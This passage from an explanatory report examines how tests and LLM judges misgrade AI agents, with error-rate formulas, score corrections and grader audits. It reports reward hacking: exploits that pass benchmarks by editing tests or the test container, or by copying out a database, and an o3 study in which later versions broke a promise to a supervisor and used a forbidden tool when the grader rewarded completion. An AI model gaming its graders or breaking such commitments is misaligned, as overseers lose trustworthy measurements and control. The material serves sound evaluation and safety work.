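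Newer judges appear considerably better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on phone tasks, and the best one on each of five benchmarks was right 88% to 95% of the time. The tasks were different, so this doesn't measure the improvement exactly. Some judges in that study also made the opposite mistake and marked successful trials as failures, for example because the last screenshot didn't show a setting the agent had changed.

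### Instructions in long logs

Judges can still struggle when they have to follow many instructions through a long record. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, studied coding agents that overstep their task, for example by changing unrelated files. Three people labelled 200 runs on four questions, and the majority label served as the standard. The table shows how often the two best judges agreed with it:

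| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5%, κ = 0.85 | 85.0%, κ = 0.08 |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0%, κ = 0.37 | 68.5%, κ = −0.12 |
| Did it leave its environment intact? | 92.5%, κ = −0.01 | 98.0%, κ = −0.01 |
| Did it use a reasonable amount of resources? | 93.5%, κ = −0.02 | 98.0%, κ = −0.01 |

Agreement was lowest on whether the agent had followed the instructions. A third judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, did about as badly, at 70.5%. Do and colleagues explain that this question requires a judge to track everything the agent did and decide whether the combined result meets every requirement. When they read the judges' reasoning, they found most disagreements in runs with exceptionally long logs. People also find long logs difficult, so some of the errors may be in the human labels.

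The high agreement figures in the last two rows are weak evidence that the judges are accurate, because agents rarely damaged their environment or wasted resources. The kappas are near zero, so the sample gives no evidence that these judges can recognise a violation. Only Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on which files the agent had read have both high agreement and a high kappa.

### From old agents to new ones

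A high kappa shows only that a judge can grade the agents in the sample. The Center for AI Safety tested whether its judge for the Remote Labor Index would also work on newer agents. The judge, itself an agent, opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The Center calibrated the judge on four earlier agents: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of their work overall, and the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. It then ran the judge on two models that had played no part in the calibration:

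| | Human evaluators | LLM judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

These figures imply that the judge's false acceptance rate rose sharply. The judge passed about 3% of the earlier deliverables, so it accepted at most about 3% of the bad ones. For GPT-5.5, even if the judge passed every acceptable deliverable, the remaining 11.7 points of its pass rate must have come from the 93.75% that people rejected, which gives a false acceptance rate of at least 12%. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives at least 11%.

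The calibration could not have revealed this, because it matched the total number of passes, which can be right even if the judge passes the wrong deliverables. A check of each verdict would have been better, but it too would have covered only earlier agents' mistakes, many of which were obvious, such as corrupted or missing files. Newer agents' failures can look like professional work until someone opens the project files, as with GPT-5.5's bathroom. The Center points out that operating professional software is among the things today's agents do worst, so the judge shares this weakness with the agents it grades.

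A change in how the Center ran the newer agents may have contributed. A second AI agent criticised their drafts, which would tend to remove the faults an AI reviewer can detect and leave the ones it can't. The models and the setup changed together, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from each.

The judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. The Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress, but kept its human evaluators because it wants to know how much work agents can do. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GDPval's automated grader, which agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

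This evidence covers one judge and two new models, on a benchmark where nearly all the work fails, which magnifies the error. If half of an agent's work were acceptable, a rise in the false acceptance rate from 3% to 12% would add less than 5 points to its score, instead of doubling or tripling it.

There is also some evidence that judges transfer well between similar tasks. In the study of mobile agents, the judge that did best on five benchmarks was tested on a sixth. For five of the six benchmarks, the study reports accuracies of 86% to 92%, at most 4.5 points below the best judge for that benchmark. But these results don't show whether a judge would stay accurate when grading a much stronger agent. Judges also transfer less well between dissimilar tasks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges at predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth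 at identifying objectively correct answers.

### Missing knowledge and misleading text

That drop in rank probably reflects a lack of knowledge. A judge can often guess which of two chatbot answers people will like, but it may have to solve a math problem itself to tell which answer is correct. Kappas for the 21 judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on preferences and from 0.27 to 0.88 on correctness, so the choice of judge matters much more when the work requires expertise.

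Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) describes how this affects coding agents. If the model that writes the code lacks information about how to use a software library, the model that judges the code probably lacks it too. Given a criterion such as "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a kit for building on a company's software), the judge relies on its own incomplete information about correct use and passes broken code. Microsoft bases this on practical experience and gives no error rates.

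Adding more judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues tested LLM judges alongside *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The same prompts tended to mislead both kinds. Most of the decision models are modified LLMs, so this is not very surprising, but it is a reason not to treat a panel of judges as independent.

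Judges also respond to wording in the work itself. An agent's work can include code comments, text copied from websites and the agent's remarks about its own performance. Any of these might contain claims that the work is correct or instructions for grading it, and the judge has to read them with the rest of the work.

Newer judges are less prone to some of these biases. None of the five 2026 LLM judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study was biased by a claim that most people preferred an answer, or by the name of a famous model, but emotional language and citations did affect them. On questions with definite answers, padding and emotional rewriting lowered their average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. These results may overstate the bias, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, and some of the citations were implausible inventions that a careful reader would distrust.

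Advani also tested judges that saw only the user's requests and the tools' outputs, not the agent's commentary. These judges still could not reliably tell real success from false success.

### What the proposed remedies achieve

Supporters of LLM judges accept that these problems exist and propose better designs. The evidence for each remedy is uneven.

Microsoft recommends writing down exactly what passes and what fails, as iPrefBench does. These criteria give the judge knowledge it may lack. Microsoft argues that a small model with explicit criteria can match a leading model with vague ones.

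Mohammadi's experiment supports the idea. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. But a checklist did not fix Advani's judges, and rubrics did not eliminate self-preference. Good criteria specify what a judge should look for, but they don't ensure that the judge finds it or treats every agent equally.

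Microsoft originally asked its LLM judge to calculate an overall score, but the judge often got the arithmetic wrong. Microsoft now asks the judge for a separate verdict on each check and adds up the results in code. According to Microsoft, this also made the verdicts more consistent.

Asking a separate question for each criterion probably does less to reduce bias. Lukassen and colleagues asked their typed decision models one question for each of six criteria and averaged the answers. This gave a lower average bias than a single question for only one of the eight models. They did not run this test on ordinary LLM judges.

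A judge that must answer yes or no has to guess when the evidence is missing. Some false rejections by the judges of mobile tasks happened this way, because the screenshots could not show whether the agent had deleted a database record. If the judge could answer "unknown", such a trial would go to a person or be checked with a database query.

The typed decision models provide the best evidence that uncertainty is informative. In most of the tests, irrelevant details reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Sending the uncertain verdicts to a second grader would therefore catch many of the unstable ones, but not all, because emotional language and citations reversed even confident verdicts. Microsoft's judges have a related option, "skipped", for criteria that don't apply, but Microsoft warns against using it merely because a case is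 hard.

Tools can help a judge check claims when they settle a narrow factual question. Microsoft's judge could find which version of a software package an agent had used but could not reliably tell whether it was the latest, and rewording the criterion did not help. Microsoft then wrote a small program to compare the version numbers, so the judge now only has to identify the version and read the program's answer. The Center for AI Safety's judge had many professional applications as tools but was still fooled, because using them properly was difficult.

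**Recalibration.** Microsoft compares its judge with human verdicts on 5 to 10 real outputs, and repeats this whenever the criteria, the judge model or the surrounding software changes. The Center's experience suggests also repeating it when there is a new agent to grade. Ten outputs are too few to establish that a judge is accurate, because a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time would still agree with people on all ten about 6% of the time.

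## How grading errors change scores and rankings

Strict tests and lenient judges distort scores in opposite directions, and the size of the distortion depends on the agent as well as the grader. Let p be an agent's true success rate, α the share of wrong work that the grader accepts and β the share of correct work that it rejects. On average, the observed pass rate q is

q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

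The first term is correct work that passes, and the second is wrong work that passes. This formula, used earlier for human reviewers, applies equally to tests and LLM judges.

Suppose a grader passes 5% of failed trials (α) and fails 20% of successful ones (β). An agent that succeeds in 60% of trials then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50%, and one that succeeds in 50% scores 42.5%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.5. When the error rates are the same for both agents, they multiply the gap by 1 − α − β, which here is 0.75. Chance variation between trials doesn't shrink with the gap, so an evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many trials (1/0.75²) to detect the difference.

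The same grader can overstate one agent's score and understate another's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader overstates an agent's score when the agent's true success rate is below α/(α + β) and understates it when the rate is above that threshold. The threshold is 20% for the strict grader above. For a lenient judge with α = 30% and β = 10%, it is 75%, so most agents get inflated scores. Weak agents gain the most, as on the Remote Labor Index, because more of their work is wrong and can be passed by mistake.

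### Reversed rankings

If a grader has the same α and β for every agent, its errors compress the scores but leave the agents in the right order (as long as α and β add up to less than 1). The order can change when the error rates differ between agents. Suppose α is 5% for two agents, but the tests reject 30% of the first agent's correct work and only 10% of the second's:

| | True success rate | β | Observed pass rate |
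|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Second agent | 50% | 10% | 47.5% |

The worse agent now leads by 3.5 points. More trials would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Error rates can differ like this for ordinary reasons. An agent that happens to choose the function names a hidden test expects will have a lower β than one that writes equally good code with other names. A model that remembers the original fix will also have a lower β. An agent that confidently reports success may have a higher α with an LLM judge. In AgentRewardBench, both the rules and the judge ranked two agents in the wrong order on some benchmarks.

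Small grading errors are enough to change rankings when agents' scores are close. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were incorrect because of inadequate tests, although correcting the solutions wrongly marked as passing lowered the average score by less than a point. Many of the misplaced agents may have been off by only a position or two.

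A judge that agrees with people on nearly all trials can still rank two agents in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out the worst case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of each agent's trials, its errors could all be false acceptances for one agent, which adds 5 points to its score, and all false rejections for another, which subtracts 5. Agreement of 95% therefore guarantees the right order only for agents more than 10 points apart. Agreement of 99% guarantees it only for gaps of more than 2 points, and leading models are often closer than that. Real judges usually make both kinds of error with every agent, so the errors partly cancel.

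A judge can also reverse a ranking if it is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, although A actually got 85 right and B got 90.

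This example assumes that the better models are right wherever the judge is, which is roughly but not exactly true of real models. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to score the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the questions right. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. A judge with a good rubric or reference answer is less prone to this problem.

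### Why false rejections matter most near the top

A perfect agent produces no wrong work, so its score is 1 − β whatever the value of α.

As agents improve, false rejections also make up more of their recorded failures. Suppose α and β are both 5%. If an agent's true success rate is 30%, the grader fails it on 68% of trials, including 1.5 percentage points where the work was correct. If the true rate is 96%, the grader fails it on 8.6% of trials, including 4.8 points where the work was correct. More than half of the recorded failures are then grading errors, so a developer who studies them to find the agent's weaknesses will mostly find problems with the tests.

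The formula assumes that every correct solution has the same probability, β, of being rejected. In practice, the rejections can be concentrated in some tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests graders written by AI agents. In one set-up with 222 tasks, the graders accepted all the correct examples on 131 tasks, some on 22 and none on 69. On 68 of those 69, the grader rejected every example, correct or incorrect.

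A grader that rejects every correct solution to a task lowers the maximum score for all agents, and more attempts don't help. It also can't favour one agent's style of solution. Tests that reject only some correct solutions are more likely to reverse a ranking, because one agent may write the accepted kind more often than another.

### Correcting a score

An evaluator who knows both error rates can turn the formula round:

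p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

With α = 5% and β = 20%, an observed score of 50% becomes 0.45/0.75 = 60%, as it should. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the same error rates, an observed score of 95% would become 120%. A result above 100% means that at least one of the assumed error rates is wrong for that agent, or that chance has pushed the score up.

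Evaluators have to estimate α and β from an audit sample, which is usually small. If the grader rejected one of 27 correct solutions, for example, β could be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%. If an agent scores 60% and α is known to be 5%, the corrected score could then be anywhere from 58% to 72%. Uncertainty about α would widen this range.

An auditor can't calculate β by regrading only the recorded failures, because that shows only what share of failures were really correct. If 40% of an agent's trials are recorded as failures and one in 27 of those was really correct, false rejections are about 1.5% of all trials. To get β, the auditor must divide that figure by the share of all trials that were really correct, which requires checking some of the passes too.

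#### When the correction makes things worse

Dividing by 1 − α − β magnifies any error in the numerator. For a judge with α and β both at 40%, the divisor is 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes a five-point error in the corrected one.

In the lenient judge example, people regrade 200 randomly chosen trials and find 100 correct and 100 wrong. The judge had accepted 90 of the correct trials and 30 of the wrong ones, so its false-positive rate α is 30% and its false-negative rate β is 10%. It then passes 58% of 5,000 further trials by the same agent. The corrected score is (0.58 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 46.7%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points. The 200 human grades alone would have given 50% with a margin of about 7 points, so the evaluator would have had a more precise estimate without the judge.

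With α and β both at 5%, the corrected score would have a margin of less than 4 points, so the judge would be well worth using. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent's true success rate is 50%, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time on both good and bad work before the correction beats careful grading alone. None of the seven judges they tested on users' preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

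#### Borrowing error rates from another agent

It is tempting to measure α and β once and use them to correct every agent's score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points better. These are the estimates of its lead:

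| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

A shared correction divides the raw gap by a single number, here about 0.38, so it can enlarge a gap that points the wrong way but cannot reverse it. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the judge graded Gemma's answers so poorly (1 − α − β was only 0.09) that the result was useless.

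This was an unusually bad judge, and the questions were not agent tasks. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge was better and its error rates for the two models were not clearly different. Gemma's true score on those questions was 0.3 points higher than the other model's, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind.

Constraining the estimated error rates can make the correction more stable. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate α, β and the success rate together, keeping α and β within ranges that are plausible given the audit sample. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. Mean squared error fell modestly, by up to 9%, or by up to 30% when they also grouped the trials by the judge's confidence.

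### Combining cheap grades with careful ones

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids the division altogether. It starts from the careful grades and uses the cheap ones to adjust for the luck of the audit sample:

estimate = careful pass rate in the audit sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other trials − judge's pass rate in the audit sample)

In the example with the lenient judge, people passed 50% of the 200 audited trials and the judge passed 60% of them. On the other 5,000 trials, the judge passed 58%. This suggests the audited trials were slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate should be slightly below 50%. In the basic version of PPI, λ is 1 and the estimate is 50 + (58 − 60) = 48%.

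A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts have little connection with people's, λ falls towards zero and the method relies on the careful grades. Here the best value is about 0.6:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Careful grades only | 50.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Inverted formula | 46.7% | ±9.5 |
| PPI | 48.0% | ±6.2 |
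| PPI++ | 48.8% | ±5.5 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI is more precise than the inverted formula in large samples. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ also put the right model ahead, but it estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

PPI requires the audited trials to resemble the rest. Suppose an evaluator reuses the audit of this agent, whose success rate the judge overstated by 10 points, for a new agent with a true success rate of 80%. If α and β stay the same, the judge will pass 78% of the new agent's trials. Basic PPI subtracts 10 points and gives 68%, while the inverted formula gives the correct 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the inverted formula for this reason. But α and β may also change, as the Center for AI Safety found when it used its judge on newer agents, and then both methods fail. Auditing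 a fresh random sample of each agent's trials solves the problem for PPI, but adds to the cost.

#### How much careful grading a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ when all it has is a random sample of careful pass-or-fail grades and a larger set of cheap ones. The most that the cheap grades can do is multiply the effective number of careful grades by

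1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the careful ones. For the lenient judge, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 careful grades are worth at most 320, however many trials the judge grades.

If the judge agrees with the careful grades no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at the task, ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge can then at best halve the number of careful grades an evaluator needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

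An LLM judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the agent it grades adds limited information to careful human grades. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, and the judge agrees with people on 90 of them. If the judge's 10 errors are accepting five failures and rejecting five successes, then half of the trials it fails were really successes. Adding its verdicts to the careful grades would help only about as much as having 25% more careful grades.

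High agreement doesn't guarantee even that much saving. If people pass 90% of this agent's trials, a judge that passes 90% of them at random would agree with people 82% of the time without reducing the human grading needed.

The limit of two does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. This may often be the case for judges with detailed criteria. For the judge in MM-ToolSandBox, the formula gives a maximum saving of about 2.1 times. The limit becomes more relevant as agents improve, because if an agent succeeds in 95% of trials, the judge must be wrong in fewer than 5% of them to exceed the limit of two.

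In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, using an LLM judge usually cut the number of careful grades needed by a factor well below two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. An LLM judge can therefore reduce the need for careful grading, but an accurate score for a new leading model will probably still require hundreds of careful grades.

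### Requiring two graders to agree

Evaluators can also combine graders on each trial. Suppose two graders each accept 20% of wrong work and reject 10% of correct work, and their errors are independent. If both must pass the work, a wrong solution gets through only when both make a mistake, so α = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But a correct solution now has to satisfy both graders, so β = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If a pass from either grader is enough, the effect is the opposite:

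| Rule | α | β | Score of an agent at 10% | Score of an agent at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 20% | 10% | 27% | 83% |
| Both must pass | 4% | 19% | 12% | 73% |
| Either may pass | 36% | 1% | 42% | 93% |

Requiring both is much more accurate for the weak agent, whose work is mostly wrong, and much less accurate for the strong one. A rule that suits a benchmark at release may therefore stop suiting it as agents improve.

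When all graders must agree to accept a piece of work, adding graders increases false rejections. Five independent graders that each reject 10% of correct work will together reject 41% of it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check whether citations are genuine, found a similar problem. LLM checkers with access to several databases tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it. They wrongly flagged 43–48% of genuine citations, compared with 5% for a cautious rule-based checker, though they also caught more of the fakes. With the same databases and matching method, changing only the rule for combining results changed the false alarm rate about 15-fold.

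#### What shared errors do

Two graders rarely make independent errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the correction. If two graders have the same α, and c is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong work, then the chance that both accept a wrong solution is

α² + c × α(1 − α)

With α = 0.2 and c = 0.3, this is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088, more than double the 0.04 for independent errors. But if the graders' verdicts on correct work have the same correlation, requiring both graders to pass the work rejects 16% of it instead of 19%.

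The loss grows with each extra grader, because the wrong solutions that pass the first few graders are the most likely to pass the next. In Han's example, half of the solutions are correct, each grader accepts 30% of wrong ones and none rejects correct work. If the errors were independent, only 0.24% of the solutions that passed five graders would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. If 10% of wrong solutions have a fault that no grader can detect, α, the share of wrong solutions accepted, can't fall below 10%, however many graders must agree.

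LLM judges seem to make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

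Without careful labels, an evaluator can't know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice. Kohli also deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, and the majority answer is a less certain standard for those questions.

Graders of different kinds can share errors too. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) chose among candidate programs for designing computer chips in two ways, by running the code and by relying on a model's assessment. Both methods chose a wrong program in 16.1% of the cases where a correct one was available, whereas independent errors would have coincided in 9.4%. Some problems are hard for any method, which probably explains part of the excess.

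*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this overlap instead of assuming that a different model will make different mistakes. An agent and its judge may agree on a wrong answer because both relied on the same outdated document, and a second judge that reads the same document is likely to agree too. The paper cites a comparison of rules for approving payments. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

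## Choosing, combining and checking graders

Combining graders does little about the errors they share, so an evaluator still has to choose graders that suit the work and check them before trusting a score. The choice depends mostly on four questions:

1. Can someone state in full, before seeing the work, what counts as success?
2. Can a program observe whether the work meets that description?
3. Which costs more, accepting bad work or rejecting good work?
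4. Is the grade for measuring an agent, for deciding whether to release it or for training a model?

### Stating success and observing it

Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict. This test works best on one requirement at a time, because few tasks are entirely clear or entirely a matter of taste. Two experts will agree on whether a customer got the right refund, but they may disagree on whether the agent was sympathetic enough.

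Even a mathematically exact statement of success can be wrong. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark where agents write software and prove that it meets formal specifications, some specifications may be impossible for any program to satisfy. Others can contradict each other, for example if one requires a list in alphabetical order and another requires the original order. *Vero* therefore lets agents submit a machine-checked proof that a task is faulty, so they aren't penalized for the fault.

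Zhang and colleagues, in their work on automatically written graders, give a useful rule for deciding what a program can check. The grader's author first lists the evidence that the grader will receive, such as the messages and the database before and after the trial. Every check must rest on something in that list. If nothing in the list could show whether the agent met a requirement, the author marks the requirement as unchecked instead of inventing a substitute. Where the database and the transcript conflict, the grader relies on the database.

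An evaluator can give the unchecked requirements to an LLM judge or a person, but may be tempted to drop them instead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automated grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether research reports are useful may end up counting their citations. The guide therefore recommends that evaluators decide explicitly whether to automate grading.

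### Which error costs more

For a security patch that nobody will review, a false acceptance usually does more harm than a false rejection, so it makes sense to require a pass from both the tests and a judge, even though this rejects more good work. But a laboratory testing whether a model is capable of a cyberattack should worry more about false rejections, because a strict grader would make the model look safer than it is.

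A search of transcripts for a rare disaster should be broad enough to miss as little as possible, because there will be few real cases and a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching for a coding agent that deleted a database.

The table applies the first three questions to five kinds of work. It assumes that the work goes straight to a user or customer.

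| Work | Can success be stated in full? | Can a program observe it? | Costlier error | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Behaviour mostly, quality only partly | Yes, by running the code | False acceptance | Tests, then an LLM judge for quality; maintainers audit the passes |
| Customer service | Mostly, except for tone | Records yes, conduct only partly | False acceptance, such as a wrong refund | Database checks, then an LLM judge for consent, policy and tone |
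| Computer use | Usually | Yes, if the grader can read files and application data | Depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone | State checks; an LLM judge where only screenshots are available |
| Research reports | Key facts yes, completeness no | Only facts with known answers | False acceptance of a convincing error | Matching for known facts, an LLM judge for sources and coverage, regular expert checks |
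| Professional deliverables | Rarely | File format, length and similar basics | False acceptance | Scripts to reject broken files, then experts |

Anthropic's guide covers two of these in more detail. Its customer service example checks that the ticket is resolved, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that any refund was at most $100. An LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it looked up. For research reports, Anthropic recommends separate checks on whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts and whether its sources are authoritative or just the first ones the agent found.

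The last row is the most expensive option, so some evaluators will want to replace the experts with an LLM judge. The Center for AI Safety's experience suggests that a judge can be used to track which agents are ahead, but not to estimate how much of their work a client would accept.

### Measuring, releasing and training

A grader that often makes mistakes can still be useful for measurement if the evaluator knows its error rates and they are similar for the agents being compared. Deciding whether to release an agent requires knowing what share of the passing trials contain bad work. Training has the strictest requirements for a grader.

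In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model honestly solves a hard task in 0.1% of attempts and stumbles on a trick that fools the grader in another 1%. The trick adds only one percentage point to the model's score, but it accounts for about 91% of the rewarded attempts, so training mostly teaches the model to cheat. As the model uses the trick more often, the grader's error rate measured before training will become out of date.

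Zhang and colleagues cite one such exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. It worked because the official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, then accepted the output as valid. A model makes far more attempts during training than in an ordinary evaluation, so it is more likely to find a flaw like this during training.

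False rejections also harm training, but usually less. If a test rejects every solution to a task, no attempt earns a reward, so the model learns little from that task. A test that rejects only some correct solutions can teach the model to write the kind that passes.

#### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves identically to one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

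They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

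| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what the grader appeared to reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more suggestible.

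The study covers only one training run of one model family, and mostly short, simple tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. But the results were similar for two other models, which Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On one measure of coding style, training had raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

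A better grader would have stopped these two models from earning rewards by editing the tests. It might not stop a model from learning to aim for whatever the grader rewards, since that strategy also earns full reward from a perfect grader. Using the same grader for training and for measuring the result is therefore risky. A developer needs a grader that played no part in training, and people to read a sample of the rewarded attempts during training.

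### Checks to run before trusting a grader

An evaluator can find many faults by giving the grader work whose correct verdict is already known:

| What the evaluator submits | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken task, a broken environment or an overly strict test |
| Nothing at all | Fail | The starting state already counts as success |
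| Several correct solutions that take different approaches | Pass | The grader enforces details that the task never stated |
| The reference solution with one part missing | Fail | A low-coverage test |
| A reply that lists every possible answer | Fail | Careless string matching |
| An attempt to change the tests or the score | Fail | The agent can reach the grader |

Zhu and colleagues show why the last two rows are needed. For some τ-bench tasks, the grader checked whether the agent's reply contained a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by copying out the whole database. These tasks, together with those an agent could pass by doing nothing, inflated scores on the airline tasks by up to 40 percentage points. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file, but an agent could overwrite the file's contents without the password and replace every test with a statement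 that one equals one.

An agent that does nothing passes any check of the final state on τ-bench's impossible requests. The grader for these tasks has to check something else, such as whether the agent consulted the rules and told the customer why it was refusing.

Wrong solutions are easy to make from correct ones. Zhang and colleagues deleted one added line from a patch, stopped a reference script partway through, corrupted one output file or left out an agent's last change to a database. They also removed individual checks from a grader to see whether any of the wrong solutions then passed. If none does, either the check was unnecessary or the set of wrong solutions is too narrow. When a verdict contradicts the expected one, a person has to decide which is right, because a patch may still work without the deleted line. Zhang and colleagues also ran each grader three times and kept only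 tasks where the verdicts matched.

The same submissions can test an LLM judge, but Microsoft advises also using real agents' work, because agents do things that nobody would think to put in a test case. For example, an agent might split a file into three or handle authentication in an unexpected part of the program.

Software can now do some of the preliminary reading. BenchGuard, described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and lists possible contradictions among them, with evidence for each. OpenAI used AI investigators in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro and says better models have made such faults much easier to find.

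#### Reading passes as well as failures

People usually read the trials graded as failures, because they want to know what went wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, audits 150 trials, all graded as failures. An audit like this can find false rejections but not false acceptances.

Random sampling is necessary for estimating error rates, but an evaluator looking for faults can be more selective. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading trials that ended in tool errors or came close to a length limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Evaluators can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some.

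Kirgis and colleagues examined transcripts from τ-bench's airline tasks and found errors and ambiguities that had understated the agents' reliability by nearly 50%. They measured reliability as pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five trials, so a single faulty trial is enough to make the whole set count as a failure.

#### Pass rates of 0% and 100%

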